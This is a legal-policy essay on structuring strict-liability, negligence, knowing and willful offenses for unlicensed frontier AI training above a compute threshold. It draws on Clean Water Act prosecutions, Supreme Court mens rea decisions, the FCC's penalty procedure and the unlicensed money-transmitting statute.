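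In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court approved a safer design in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*, which concerned penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for mishandling customers' location data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had investigated, considered the companies' written replies and issued penalty orders without a jury. The Court found no constitutional violation, by a vote of 8 to 1, because a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins. The company can have a jury in that lawsuit, and the jury decides the facts afresh, giving no weight to the FCC's findings.

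The arrangement is unusual because courts reviewing most agencies' decisions defer to the agency's findings, as The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (2026) notes. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *After FCC v. AT&T* criticizes the ruling, arguing that it might restore the agency control over initial decisions that many people thought *Jarkesy* had forbidden. This criticism has some force, since a company may pay a doubtful fine to stay on good terms with its regulator. A developer that needs a license every year would be under more pressure to do this than a phone company is.

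Congress could adapt the FCC's penalty procedure for an AI agency. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists the features that seem to matter: no penalty for refusing to pay, no interest on the unpaid amount, and no use of the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The last feature complicates licensing, because an agency would want to consider a developer's past violations when reviewing a new application. However, the Court's opinion allows the FCC to consider the facts behind an unpaid order, as long as the company can contest them again. An AI agency could therefore refuse a license because a developer's logs showed an unlicensed run, but not merely because the developer had not paid a fine.

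This design would also make the agency depend on the Justice Department, which may be too busy to sue or have other priorities. Congress could avoid that by giving the agency the power to sue on its own. The Congressional Research Service also describes an alternative in which companies choose between a quicker hearing at the agency and a federal trial.

Strict liability seems more attractive if a jury hears the case, because the jury would have to decide only who ran the computation, whether the total exceeded the threshold and whether there was a license. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a Clean Water Act case, the Supreme Court held that a jury decides liability for a civil penalty but a judge may set the amount. If mental state affects only the amount, a judge can consider it. If the statute created separate tiers with different maximums, as the banking law does, a developer could argue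 that a jury must decide which tier applies. Congress would have to weigh that risk against the protection that a low maximum gives blameless developers.

The U.S. Supreme Court may soon change these rules. In the pending case *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026), it will decide whether the Labor Department may use its own proceedings, rather than a court, to collect money from farms that break the terms of a program for foreign workers. The justices appeared divided at the November 10 argument, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine for law violations* (2026). The government's lawyer called a rule that civil penalties always belong in court "the nuclear option". An AI law written now should give the agency a way to bring cases to a jury trial, because that option would survive either ruling.

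### Why strict liability usually stops here

Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind because a conviction condemns the person as well as the act and may take away their liberty. The main American exception is the public-welfare offense, a regulatory crime that does not require the usual proof of fault and is meant to protect the public from dangerous goods or activities.

*United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) is the classic example. A drug company bought medicines from manufacturers, put its own labels on them and shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of its president, Joseph Dotterweich, without proof that he knew anything was wrong. It reasoned that Congress had put the risk on people with some responsibility for a public danger, since customers could not protect themselves. *United States v. Park* (1975), in which a supermarket president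 was fined a total of $250 over rodents in a company warehouse, confirmed the principle but allowed a defense for an executive who was powerless to prevent the violation.

The Supreme Court limited criminal liability without proof of fault in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, took rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, apparently believing that the government had abandoned them, and sold them for a profit of $84. The statute on taking government property did not clearly require criminal intent, but the Court required it because stealing is an old and shameful crime. The Court explained that public-welfare offenses usually carry small penalties and that a conviction for one does little damage to a person's reputation.

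*Staples v. United States* (1994) is the most important case for AI. Harold Staples owned a rifle that somebody had altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired automatically for him. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the gun illegal, since many Americans own guns lawfully and the penalty, up to ten years in prison, was severe. It suggested that public-welfare offenses should not be felonies, but did not make that a firm rule.

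If a statute made unlicensed training a felony without mentioning mental state, courts applying *Staples* would probably add a knowledge requirement. Frontier training resembles selling drugs in that the company can inspect the activity and the public can't. But the fact that makes the run illegal is as hidden as the altered part in Staples's rifle, and the computing is otherwise lawful.

Congress could avoid this problem by stating clearly that no mental state is required, because these decisions mostly interpret statutes that leave the question open. The Constitution is a weaker obstacle. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because she had merely been living in the city and had no reason to know of the duty. Running 20,000 chips for five months is active conduct, so a clearly worded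 misdemeanor with a modest fine would probably stand. A long prison term without proof of fault would invite a serious constitutional challenge, and it would be unjust even if the courts upheld it.

The modest misdemeanor would have little practical use, because prosecutors would have to prove the total beyond a reasonable doubt, while the agency could collect a much larger civil penalty on weaker evidence.

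Some scholars still want strict-liability crimes for AI developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposed them for developers whose AI agents cause large-scale harm to society. Krook was writing about British law and agents that commit crimes by hiring people online, where the developer, the user and the hired worker may all lack criminal intent. He compared AI development to chemical manufacturing and argued that strict liability would make developers more vigilant, deter others and put the risk on the business that creates it. He acknowledged that users still find ways around safeguards after many years of research, so developers might be punished for failures they are already trying to prevent.

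That difficulty is much smaller for unlicensed training. A developer cannot foresee everything users will do with its model, but it can stop a training run on its own chips. In that respect, strict liability suits a licensing rule better than it suits the harms Krook had in mind. But his reasons for strict liability apply equally well to a civil fine, which can be large enough to matter without a criminal conviction.

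## Misdemeanors for negligent unlicensed training

A negligence misdemeanor would be the lowest tier with a possible prison sentence. It would apply to people who did not know that their training run needed a license but would have known with reasonable care. Such crimes are unusual. The best-known one is in the Clean Water Act. *Criminal Negligence Prosecutions Under the Federal Clean Water Act* (Solow and Sarachan, 2002) identifies only one other in federal environmental law, a Clean Air Act provision on negligent releases that endanger people.

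### What prosecutors would have to prove

Prosecutors would still have to prove the training, the total compute and the missing license. They would also have to show that the defendant had a duty of care, did less than that duty required, and thereby caused the run to cross the threshold without a license. Congress can easily create that duty by imposing it on anyone who directs training on a large enough cluster.

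A jury should acquit a careless developer if its carelessness did not cause the unlicensed training. For example, a developer might skip a monthly check of its monitoring software, but the check would not have found the fault that let training pass the limit. A developer that never measured its compute has no such defense. It could only argue that it would have kept training even if it had known the total, which would have been a felony.

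Not knowing the total would be no defense either. A jury convicted David Ortiz of negligently discharging a pollutant into the Colorado River, but the trial judge threw out the verdict, ruling that a conviction required Ortiz to know the pollutant would reach protected water. Judge Lucero (2005) reversed that ruling for the Tenth Circuit because the Clean Water Act covers any act of ordinary negligence that leads to a discharge.

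### What careful conduct would look like

The most basic precaution is to track how much compute the run uses. At 40% utilization, the hypothetical run performs about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day. After one week of logs, the developer could have projected a total of 1.04 × 10^26 over 150 days and would still have had more than four months to shorten the run or apply for a license.

Developers can also count operations without measuring utilization. A common rule of thumb for standard model designs multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on, and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

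6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

A second calculation would expose faulty monitoring software, so it is an obvious requirement for a standard of care. But a careful developer whose software undercounted would then be blameless only if it had also done that calculation. Because what counts as careless depends heavily on which checks people expect, the agency should publish its list of expected checks before anyone faces prosecution.

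A careful developer also keeps a margin for error. Judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known test of how much care is enough in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. If an extra check costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of preventing an unlicensed run, the developer should pay for it if the run would do more than $5 million of harm. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm done by an unlicensed run that injures no one, so Hand's test gives little guidance here. A fixed rule would work better, such as requiring any developer that forecasts using more than 80% of the compute threshold to send the agency monthly compute totals.

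Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to forget, because a different team often does them months later. Suppose initial training ends at 0.91 × 10^26 operations and two product teams each fine-tune their own copy of the model with another 0.06 × 10^26. Each copy's total is 0.97 × 10^26, which is under the threshold, but the company has used 1.03 × 10^26. Reasonable care means asking the agency which figure matters if the counting rules don't specify it, and assigning someone to keep the running total if they do.

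The last precaution is to check the license before training starts. A company might assume that the agency has approved its pending application, or that a license for one cluster covers another, and a phone call to the agency would prevent either mistake.

A developer is negligent if it runs 20,000 chips for five months without ever calculating how much compute it is using. Prosecutors might well doubt that the company simply failed to check, and look for evidence that it deliberately avoided finding out, which can support a felony charge.

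### A backhoe in Alaska

Most real cases would be harder to decide than that one, and the outcome could depend on whether the law requires ordinary or gross negligence. The leading decision on that question is Judge David Thompson's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *United States of America v. Edward Hanousek, Jr* (1999), which followed an oil spill in Alaska.

In May 1994 Edward Hanousek, the roadmaster of a railroad that runs inland from the port of Skagway, took over a project to quarry rock beside the track, 200 feet above the Skagway River. A high-pressure oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the rails. Before he took over, the contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline with railroad ties, sand and gravel, as was customary when heavy machinery worked nearby. Under Hanousek, the only further protection along the 1,000-foot site was the movable platform the backhoe stood on.

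On the evening of October 1, while Hanousek was off duty and at home, a backhoe operator loaded a train and noticed that some rocks had fallen near the track. He drove off the platform to sweep them away and hit the pipe, which lay under only a few inches of soil there. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil reached the river.

The trial judge told the jury that negligence meant "the failure to use reasonable care". Hanousek had wanted the Model Penal Code's test, "a gross deviation from the standard of care that a reasonable person would observe". The jury convicted him of negligent discharge and acquitted him of conspiring to mislead the Coast Guard. Prosecutors did not charge the backhoe operator. Hanousek received six months in prison, six months in a halfway house, six months of supervised release and a $5,000 fine.

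Thompson upheld the conviction mainly on the wording of the statute. The Clean Water Act doesn't define "negligently", so he gave the word its ordinary meaning. He also pointed out that Congress had written "gross negligence" in the Act's civil penalty for oil spills and could have done the same in the criminal section. Hanousek argued that Congress added the civil wording in 1990, after it wrote the criminal provision, but the court presumed that Congress knew what its earlier laws said.

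The argument from wording is sound within its limits, but there is little sign that Congress thought hard about the choice. Ventry notes in *Murky Water* that Congress never explained which kind of negligence it meant. The best evidence of what it meant is Representative Harsha's remark in the 1972 floor debate that the bill already allowed a criminal charge for "simple negligence".

The Supreme Court declined to hear Hanousek's case in January 2000. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented and objected to the Ninth Circuit's treating Clean Water Act crimes as public-welfare offenses. Thomas argued that this narrow category should not cover people who use "standard equipment" for ordinary industrial work. Anyone in a modern industry knows that regulations apply and that accidents can hurt people, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would extend the category to almost every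 industrial crime. He also thought the Act's penalties were too heavy for a public-welfare offense, since a second negligent violation carries up to two years in prison. He took no position on whether punishing ordinary negligence is unconstitutional.

### The courts since *Hanousek*

The Tenth Circuit adopted the ordinary-negligence standard in Ortiz's case, and the Fifth Circuit adopted it in *United States of America v. J. Jeffrey Pruett* (2012), the case of an executive who ran 28 wastewater plants in Louisiana. Pruett's lawyers, like Hanousek's, had proposed an instruction based on the Model Penal Code, but the court held that the plain meaning of "negligent" ruled it out. Andrews counted at least three federal appeals courts that accept ordinary negligence (*Mens Rea in the CWA*, 2016), and none appears to have required gross negligence.

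The Third Circuit's position is unclear. In 1979 it upheld convictions after a trial judge had given an ordinary-negligence instruction, but it didn't address the instruction directly. In a later case against a cast-iron pipe foundry, Judge Fuentes (2012) considered a challenge to the negligence instruction under the invited-error doctrine, which concerns mistakes that a party itself encouraged. The trial judge in the foundry case had applied *Hanousek* but criticized its use of a civil provision to interpret a criminal one. The Fifth Circuit answered that *Hanousek* had only compared the two provisions' wording.

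*Pruett* also makes Thomas's objection less important for a new law. The Fifth Circuit had earlier refused to treat the Clean Water Act as creating public-welfare offenses, a position consistent with Thomas's. It still upheld the ordinary-negligence standard, because courts need the public-welfare doctrine only when a statute leaves the mental state unclear, and the Act uses the word "negligently". Courts would almost certainly read the same word in an AI licensing law the same way, so Congress would have to specify gross negligence if it wanted that standard.

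### The case against prison for carelessness

Bloomberg Law's *Simple Negligence and Clean Water Act Criminal Liability* (2010) makes the fullest case for raising the standard. It argues that a plant manager could face prison under the present standard for turning the wrong valve. It also argues that the threat of prison doesn't prevent such accidents, because they aren't deliberate, and that cleanup costs are a better deterrent. BP had spent about $6.1 billion on its Gulf cleanup by September 2010. According to the paper, the threat also frightens conscientious employees and may leave managers afraid to make ordinary decisions.

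The article's historical argument is stronger. Early pollution laws relied on criminal courts for every kind of violation because no agency could impose civil penalties. The EPA can now fine careless polluters without a conviction, so the original reason for treating them as criminals no longer applies. The article accepts that prosecutors have used the negligence provision sparingly, but warns that public anger after a disaster creates pressure to find a scapegoat.

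The deterrence argument is only partly right. Although Hanousek could not have decided to prevent that particular swing of the backhoe, he could have decided to protect the pipe. The law punishes the failure to take precautions, and people choose which precautions to take. This is especially true of AI training, where managers have months to decide whether to meter a run's compute. The article's point about cleanup costs weakens its case here, since a developer that crosses a compute threshold has nothing to clean up and so has less reason of its own to be careful.

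The historical argument applies to AI licensing almost unchanged. A licensing law would create an agency that could impose civil penalties for carelessness from the start, without going to a criminal court. A misdemeanor would mainly add a threat to individuals, because a company can pay a fine and leave its managers unpunished. Congress could also create that threat with personal fines or bans.

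### Replies from the government's side

Waxman, Schiffer and Durkee, the government's lawyers in *Hanousek v. United States*, answered several of these complaints when they opposed Supreme Court review. They wrote that negligence, unlike strict liability, is a traditional form of fault, because the defendant has fallen short of a standard that people can reasonably be expected to meet. Hanousek had a specialized job in a heavily regulated field and was supervising dynamite and heavy equipment beside a fuel line. A first offense was also only a misdemeanor.

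State courts have divided on whether ordinary negligence is enough for a criminal conviction. Waxman and colleagues cited *State v. Hazelwood* (1997), in which Alaska's Supreme Court accepted an ordinary-negligence standard in the prosecution of the captain of the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. In 1980, according to Bloomberg Law, Florida's Supreme Court struck down part of a state pollution law that punished "mere negligent conduct", finding that the law gave people no clear standard for judging their own behavior.

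The point about expertise fits AI developers well. Thomas worried about construction workers with backhoes. A single AI chip may be standard equipment, as a backhoe is, but a collection of 20,000 is not, and it is fair to expect whoever directs that many chips to know the rules.

The point about danger applies less well to training runs. A ruptured pipeline does damage at once, and Hanousek knew the pipeline was there. Passing 10^26 operations does not suddenly make a training run more dangerous, and the resulting model may be harmless. The misdemeanor would mostly punish a careless failure to ask permission. That can still be worth punishing, since the agency cannot examine a run it doesn't know about. But it is a weaker reason for prison than an oil spill.

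A low maximum sentence protects defendants only if sentences for separate violations can't be added together. James Hong, who controlled a wastewater business but held no formal title in it, was sentenced to 36 months for several negligent violations because the judge made some of the sentences consecutive. Solow and Sarachan also note that federal sentencing guidelines used the same formulas for negligent and knowing pollution, although judges could go lower for negligence. Hanousek's guideline range was 10 to 16 months, even though the maximum for his crime was 12. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, but an AI law should still treat each unlicensed training run as one offense, however many days it lasted.

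Prosecutors have used negligence charges under the Clean Water Act sparingly. Solow and Sarachan, who had both led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, found only 117 such cases from 1987 to 2000, about eight a year. From 1987 to 1997, they made up 86 of 1,350 federal environmental prosecutions, about 6%. Roughly two-thirds of the 117 cases included individual defendants.

The cases fell into four groups. Some involved extraordinary harm, like the Exxon Valdez spill. Others combined serious harm with gross negligence, as when a maker of car lights released more than 1.5 million gallons of wastewater and killed over 100 tons of fish in Indiana's White River. In the third group, prosecutors accepted a negligence plea as a compromise, and in the fourth, they added negligence to more serious charges. They rarely charged anyone purely for poor supervision. Even Hanousek, an apparent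 exception, had originally faced the cover-up charge as well.

These figures come from former officials describing a policy they had helped carry out, and *Hanousek* itself began during their tenure, but the counts are detailed and the critics at Bloomberg Law accept the general picture. It is less clear how well the figures apply to AI. Prosecutors can ignore most careless pollution because there is so much of it. Unlicensed frontier runs would be rare and make headlines, so each might attract the kind of pressure the critics fear after a big spill.

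### Washington turns against weak mental-state requirements

Federal policy has since moved toward the critics. On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. For regulations that carry criminal penalties, the order describes prosecution as most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a regulation requires and willingly choose not to comply. A careless developer doesn't fit that description, because it didn't choose to break the rule.

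The order gave agencies a year to list their criminal regulations and the mental state each one requires. It also directed them to state the required mental state in new rules and to explain how they decide which cases to send to prosecutors. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission were among the agencies that published referral policies that summer. The order suggests that agencies consider the harm caused or risked, the defendant's potential gain, any specialized knowledge or license, and awareness that the conduct was unlawful. Specialized knowledge would weigh against a frontier developer, and potential gain probably would too, so a developer might be referred even if it was only careless.

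The order does not prevent Congress from creating a crime of negligence, and a later president could revoke it. It also exempts enforcement of laws related to national security or defense, which might include AI licensing. But Congress would probably leave the counting rules to an agency's regulations, and if the order applied, the agency would have to specify the mental state required for each element. A statute that punished "negligent violations" without further detail would leave unclear which elements negligence applies to.

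Bills such as the Mens Rea Reform Act of 2025 would set a default mental state for federal crimes whose text doesn't specify one. That default should not affect a law that expressly says "negligently." The bigger obstacle is political, since some legislators who want to narrow regulatory crimes would presumably oppose a new one for carelessness. A misdemeanor that prosecutors have instructions to avoid charging would also not deter many people.

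### Where criminal liability could start

Congress could start criminal liability at gross negligence or recklessness instead, and leave everything below that to civil penalties. The table shows where several mistakes would probably fall.

| What the developer did | Crime starts at ordinary negligence | Crime starts at gross negligence | Crime starts at recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took every expected precaution, but a hidden software fault spoiled the count | Civil penalty | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |
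| Measured initial training but forgot to add fine-tuning | Misdemeanor | Probably civil penalty | Civil penalty |
| Assumed that the agency had approved a pending application | Misdemeanor | Could be either | Civil penalty |
| Never estimated or measured the total | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor | Civil penalty, unless somebody suspected the truth |
| Suspected that the run would cross the threshold and carried on | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor | Misdemeanor |

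Gross negligence seems the best starting standard for the misdemeanor. It leaves ordinary negligence to the agency but still covers a company that runs an enormous cluster and never measures its training compute. Little enforcement would be lost in practice, since Bloomberg Law argues that prosecutors could still bring most of the negligence cases they now pursue.

"Gross negligence" needs a definition because lawyers use the term in two ways. Under the Model Penal Code's test, a person can be grossly negligent without noticing the risk. The dictionary definition that Bloomberg Law quotes requires a "conscious" act in reckless disregard of a duty, which is close to recklessness. A developer that never thought about its total compute might escape conviction under that definition, so the Code's wording is the safer choice.

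Courts can also consider how long a company left a known problem unfixed. The oil company CITGO received a $6 million civil penalty for spilling wastewater, and the government appealed the penalty as too low (Southwick's opinion in *United States of America v. CITGO Petroleum Corporation*). In discussing whether CITGO had been grossly negligent, the Fifth Circuit stressed its long delay in fixing the problem and gave it little credit for "almost winning a highly risky gamble", according to 600camp's *Guidelines for "clearly erroneous" review in setting a CWA fine* (2013). A developer that knew for months that its compute meter was unreliable would be in a similar position.

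Starting criminal liability at recklessness would be fairer to individuals, since it would punish only people who were aware of the risk. It would cover an executive who suspects that a run will cross the threshold and tells the engineers to continue. But it would also give companies a reason not to forecast a run's size, because a forecast near the threshold is the evidence a prosecutor would need. Congress could fix most of this problem with a metering duty like the Clean Water Act's, making it a misdemeanor to knowingly run a large cluster without a working meter. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that managers suspected the run would cross the threshold.

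## Felonies for knowing and for willful unlicensed training

In the invented case, a felony for "knowingly" training without a license would probably cover both the knowing developer, which had never heard of the license rule, and the concealing developer, which knew the rule and hid the run. A felony for "willfully" doing so would usually cover only the concealing developer.

### What polluters have to know

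The leading decision on "knowingly" in the Clean Water Act is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1994). Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage plant near Sandy Beach, a popular surfing beach on Oahu. When surplus sludge built up in 1988, they told two employees to pump it straight into the ocean. Over about fourteen months the plant did this about 40 times, mostly at night, and released 436,000 pounds of solids. The sludge bypassed the plant's sampling equipment.

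The managers admitted the dumping but said they had thought the plant's permit allowed it. The trial judge told jurors that the government did not have to prove the defendants knew their acts were unlawful, and the jury convicted them on six of 31 counts. The Ninth Circuit upheld sentences of 21 months for Weitzenhoff and 33 months for Mariani. The committee reports behind the 1987 amendments referred to people who "cause" a violation, and the court concluded that polluters can be convicted if they know what they are doing, even if they don't know the permit's terms or that a permit exists.

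Several judges wanted the full court to rehear the case, calling it "a case of exceptional importance", according to Carmichael's law journal note, which criticizes the decision. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld argued that the ruling made felons of people doing useful work who did not know the one thing that made their conduct criminal. This is a serious objection to the rule, though these defendants were not the best example of the problem, since they were managers who pumped sludge at night.

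The Second Circuit agreed with *Weitzenhoff* in the case of Robert Hopkins, a vice president at a Connecticut manufacturer that discharged zinc into a river. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in 1995, when a weekly water sample contained too much zinc, he had employees throw it away and take another. If that one also contained too much, he usually had them dilute it with tap water or run it through a paper coffee filter. He received 21 months in prison.

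Hopkins argued that the Act's graduated penalties showed that Congress had reserved the felony for people who knew they were breaking the law. The government correctly replied that the Act's three levels of fault are distinct even without requiring that knowledge. Legislators who want a tiered law to have a separate tier for people who know they are breaking the law have to add one.

### Knowing the size of the run

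Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew the facts. In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), the Fifth Circuit reversed the convictions of Attique Ahmad, a gas station owner in Conroe, Texas, because the jury instructions did not clearly require proof that he knew what liquid he was discharging. Water had leaked into one of his tanks, and he emptied it with a rented pump, sending several thousand gallons of gasoline into the street and the sewer. He said he thought he was pumping out water.

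During the 2014 drought, James Lucero charged construction companies a fee to dump dirt on land near San Francisco Bay. Parts of the land were legally wetlands, but the site was dry that summer, so he might not have realized this. In *United States v. James Lucero* (2021), the Ninth Circuit majority ordered a new trial because nobody had told the jurors that they could convict him only if he knew the dirt was going "into water".

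But Lucero did not have to know that the site legally counted as "waters of the United States". The majority treated that phrase as a jurisdictional element, meaning one that gives Congress authority over the conduct and normally has nothing to do with how wrongful it was. Judge Bridget Bade disagreed because, according to the Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin March 2021* (2021), she thought this element also determined whether the conduct was criminal.

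An AI statute would probably also have a jurisdictional element, such as an effect on interstate commerce, which developers would not need to know about. The compute threshold should not be treated the same way, though a prosecutor might argue that it only marks which runs fall under federal authority. The threshold separates runs that anyone may start from runs that need permission, so it is central to the offense. A developer whose software reported 0.91 × 10^26 operations when the true total was 1.04 × 10^26 is in the same position as Ahmad with his tank.

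A mistake about the counting rules is different because it is a mistake about what the law means. Suppose a developer knows it performed 0.91 × 10^26 operations in initial training and 0.13 × 10^26 in fine-tuning, but believes that fine-tuning doesn't count. Similarly, Weitzenhoff and Mariani knew what they had pumped into the sea, and their reading of the permit was no defense.

### Knowing that there is no license

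A company that knows its compute total might apply for a license and mistake the automatic receipt for approval. Whether its training is a felony then depends on whether "knowingly" also covers the words "without a license".

Courts in hazardous-waste cases have mostly held that prosecutors need not prove the defendant knew a permit was missing. In *United States v. Hoflin* (1989), the Ninth Circuit did not require that proof against a city's director of public works. A later case involved Kelley Technical Coatings, an industrial paint maker that handled toluene, lead and nickel but had never applied for a permit to store its waste. As Ventry describes the case, jurors needed to find only that the company knowingly treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste. The Department of Justice found one contrary remark, made by the Third Circuit in 1984, but it was not part of that court's ruling.

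*United States v. Speach* (1992) is an exception. Speach had sent hazardous waste to a facility with no permit, and the Ninth Circuit required more knowledge from him because the facility was in a better position to know its own permit status. Judge Pamela Rymer, dissenting, thought the court's reading of a parallel clause in *Hoflin* ruled out that requirement. The majority's distinction would be useful in an AI law because a developer can check its own license, while the cloud company that rents it 20,000 chips may have only the developer's word that it has one.

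The pollution cases rely on a premise that may not carry over to AI: anyone who knowingly handles "dangerous or deleterious devices or products or obnoxious waste materials" must expect regulation and can be presumed to know about it. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), in which a company shipped acid without describing it as corrosive on the shipping papers. Someone who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would not be guilty.

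The Court refused to apply that presumption to food stamps in *Liparota v. United States* (1985). Frank Liparota, who co-owned a restaurant, bought stamps from an undercover agent for much less than their face value. The statute covered anyone who "knowingly" acquired stamps "in any manner not authorized" by law. The Court required proof that he knew the purchase was unauthorized.

Frontier training falls between the acid and food stamp cases because it is a huge industrial undertaking but does not involve a poison. If Congress left the matter open, a court could rule either way.

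The Supreme Court's recent decisions favor the developer. In *Rehaif*, which involved gun possession by an immigrant unlawfully in the country, the Court treated a mistake about one's own legal status as a possible excuse, unlike ignorance of the criminal law. The company that misread its receipt made the same kind of mistake about its own status.

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) is closer still. Juries had convicted two doctors of illegally prescribing opioids and other drugs. The drug laws make it a crime, "except as authorized", to knowingly distribute a controlled substance, and both doctors denied knowing that their prescriptions were unauthorized. The government proposed a test of whether a doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to stay within the rules. The Court rejected that test because it would make guilt depend on the thoughts of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. Once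 a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting without authorization or intended to.

The Court in *Ruan* reasoned mainly that authorization separates useful prescribing from drug dealing. A license would do the same for AI training, so a court would probably require proof that the developer knew it had no license, unless the statute clearly provided otherwise. This requirement would rarely hinder prosecutors, because companies nearly always know whether an agency has approved their application. A company that mistakenly believed it had a license, for example because it misread a receipt, would face the misdemeanor or a civil penalty instead.

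The statute's wording could determine whether prosecutors must prove only that a developer knew it had no license, or also that it knew it needed one. Since *Rehaif*, appeals courts have required proof that gun defendants knew of their own felony convictions, but not that they knew felons may not own guns. A ban on knowingly training "without a license" could work the same way and cover a developer that knew it had no license but had never heard of the rule. A ban on knowingly training "except as authorized" might not, because under *Liparota* and *Ruan* that developer could argue that it did not know the run was unauthorized. A drafter who chose the second phrase could therefore turn a knowing felony into a willful one by accident.

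### What "willfully" adds

In *Bryan*, the case about selling guns without a license, the Court gave "willfully" its usual meaning of knowing that the conduct is unlawful. One reason was that the gun statute used "knowingly" for some offenses and "willfully" for others, so "willfully" had to require more. Courts would probably apply the same reasoning to an AI law that contained both felonies.

Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his *Bryan* dissent that if awareness of any illegality is enough, a gun dealer might be guilty because he knew his car was double-parked. Similarly, an AI developer might know that the gas turbines powering its data center lack an air-pollution permit, but not know that the training itself needs a license. Calling that a willful violation of the licensing rule would be absurd, but *Bryan* does not clearly exclude it.

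Tax law avoids the problem by requiring knowledge of the specific duty. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns because, he said, he believed wages were not income. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law is a defense even if it is unreasonable, although jurors may doubt that anyone honestly holds a very unreasonable belief. Cheek's belief that the income tax was unconstitutional was no defense, because people who have studied a law closely enough to reject it know what it requires. An AI executive who ignored the licensing rule because he considered training protected speech would lose for the same reason.

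*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) took the requirement further. Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay down a debt. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, so he went to local banks and bought cashier's checks for just under $10,000 each. He clearly knew about the reporting rule and was avoiding it, but the Court reversed his conviction because the jury had not been required to find that he knew it was illegal to break up the cash in this way. Later that year Congress removed the willfulness requirement from that crime.

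The table shows how these readings would apply to several developers that each ran 1.04 × 10^26 operations without a license.

| What the developer knew | "Knowingly", whatever it believed about its license | "Knowingly", including that it had no license | "Willfully", as in *Bryan* | "Willfully", as in *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly believed the total was under the threshold | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
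| Knew the total but mistook a receipt for a license | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knew the total but had never heard of the rule | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knew the total but honestly relied on bad advice that the run was exempt | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knew the total and that the run was illegal somehow, but not why | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
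| Knew the total and the licensing rule | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The stricter reading of "willfully" seems better for unlicensed AI training if the felony carries a long sentence, because the duty to get a license depends on a technical threshold, much as the duty to report currency does. The stricter reading would also be easier for prosecutors to meet than it is in tax cases if the agency sent warning letters to the few companies with enough chips for frontier training.

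### Moving money without a license

Congress has already created a crime that closely resembles unlicensed training. Section 1960 of Title 18 makes it a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Sending money for customers is lawful and mostly harmless, and the basic offense is doing it without permission.

The original 1992 version covered people who knew that their money-transmitting business was illegal. Since Congress rewrote it in the Patriot Act of 2001, the statute has covered anyone who "knowingly" runs such a business without a required state license, "whether or not the defendant knew" that it needed one. The operator must still know what kind of business he is running and probably also that it is unlicensed. In *United States v. Talebnejad* (2006), the Fourth Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge to the "whether or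 not" clause.

An AI law could borrow that clause and settle in one line a question that courts spent years deciding under the Clean Water Act. The clause would arguably be fairer to AI developers than to money transmitters, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run has certainly spoken to a lawyer, while a grocer who wires cash abroad for his neighbors may never have.

Section 1960 also covers businesses that fail to register with the Treasury Department. It separately covers transmitting money that the defendant knows came from a crime, or that is meant to support one.

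In April 2025 a Justice Department memorandum from Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche sharply limited prosecutors' use of the first two versions in cases involving digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. Cohen, Wible and colleagues explain in *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* that prosecutors should not charge licensing or registration violations in these cases without evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. Exceptions need the deputy attorney general's approval.

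The policy requires more than *Bryan* does, because the defendant must have known about the licensing requirement itself. Congress deliberately removed that kind of knowledge requirement in 2001, and the department restored it for cryptocurrency companies but not for the grocer. The memorandum also discourages cases based on "diffuse decisions made at lower levels" of a company, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses DOJ Limits on Crypto Prosecutions* (2025). An AI company where an engineer knew the total and a lawyer knew the rule would fit that description well.

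Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors can still bring cases, partly because the Treasury has long published guidance on which virtual-currency businesses must register, which makes ignorance harder to claim. Still, the episode shows the risk of relying on a broad knowing felony. One administration can restrict it to willful violations by memorandum, and the next can expand it again, perhaps while a developer is partway through a long training run.

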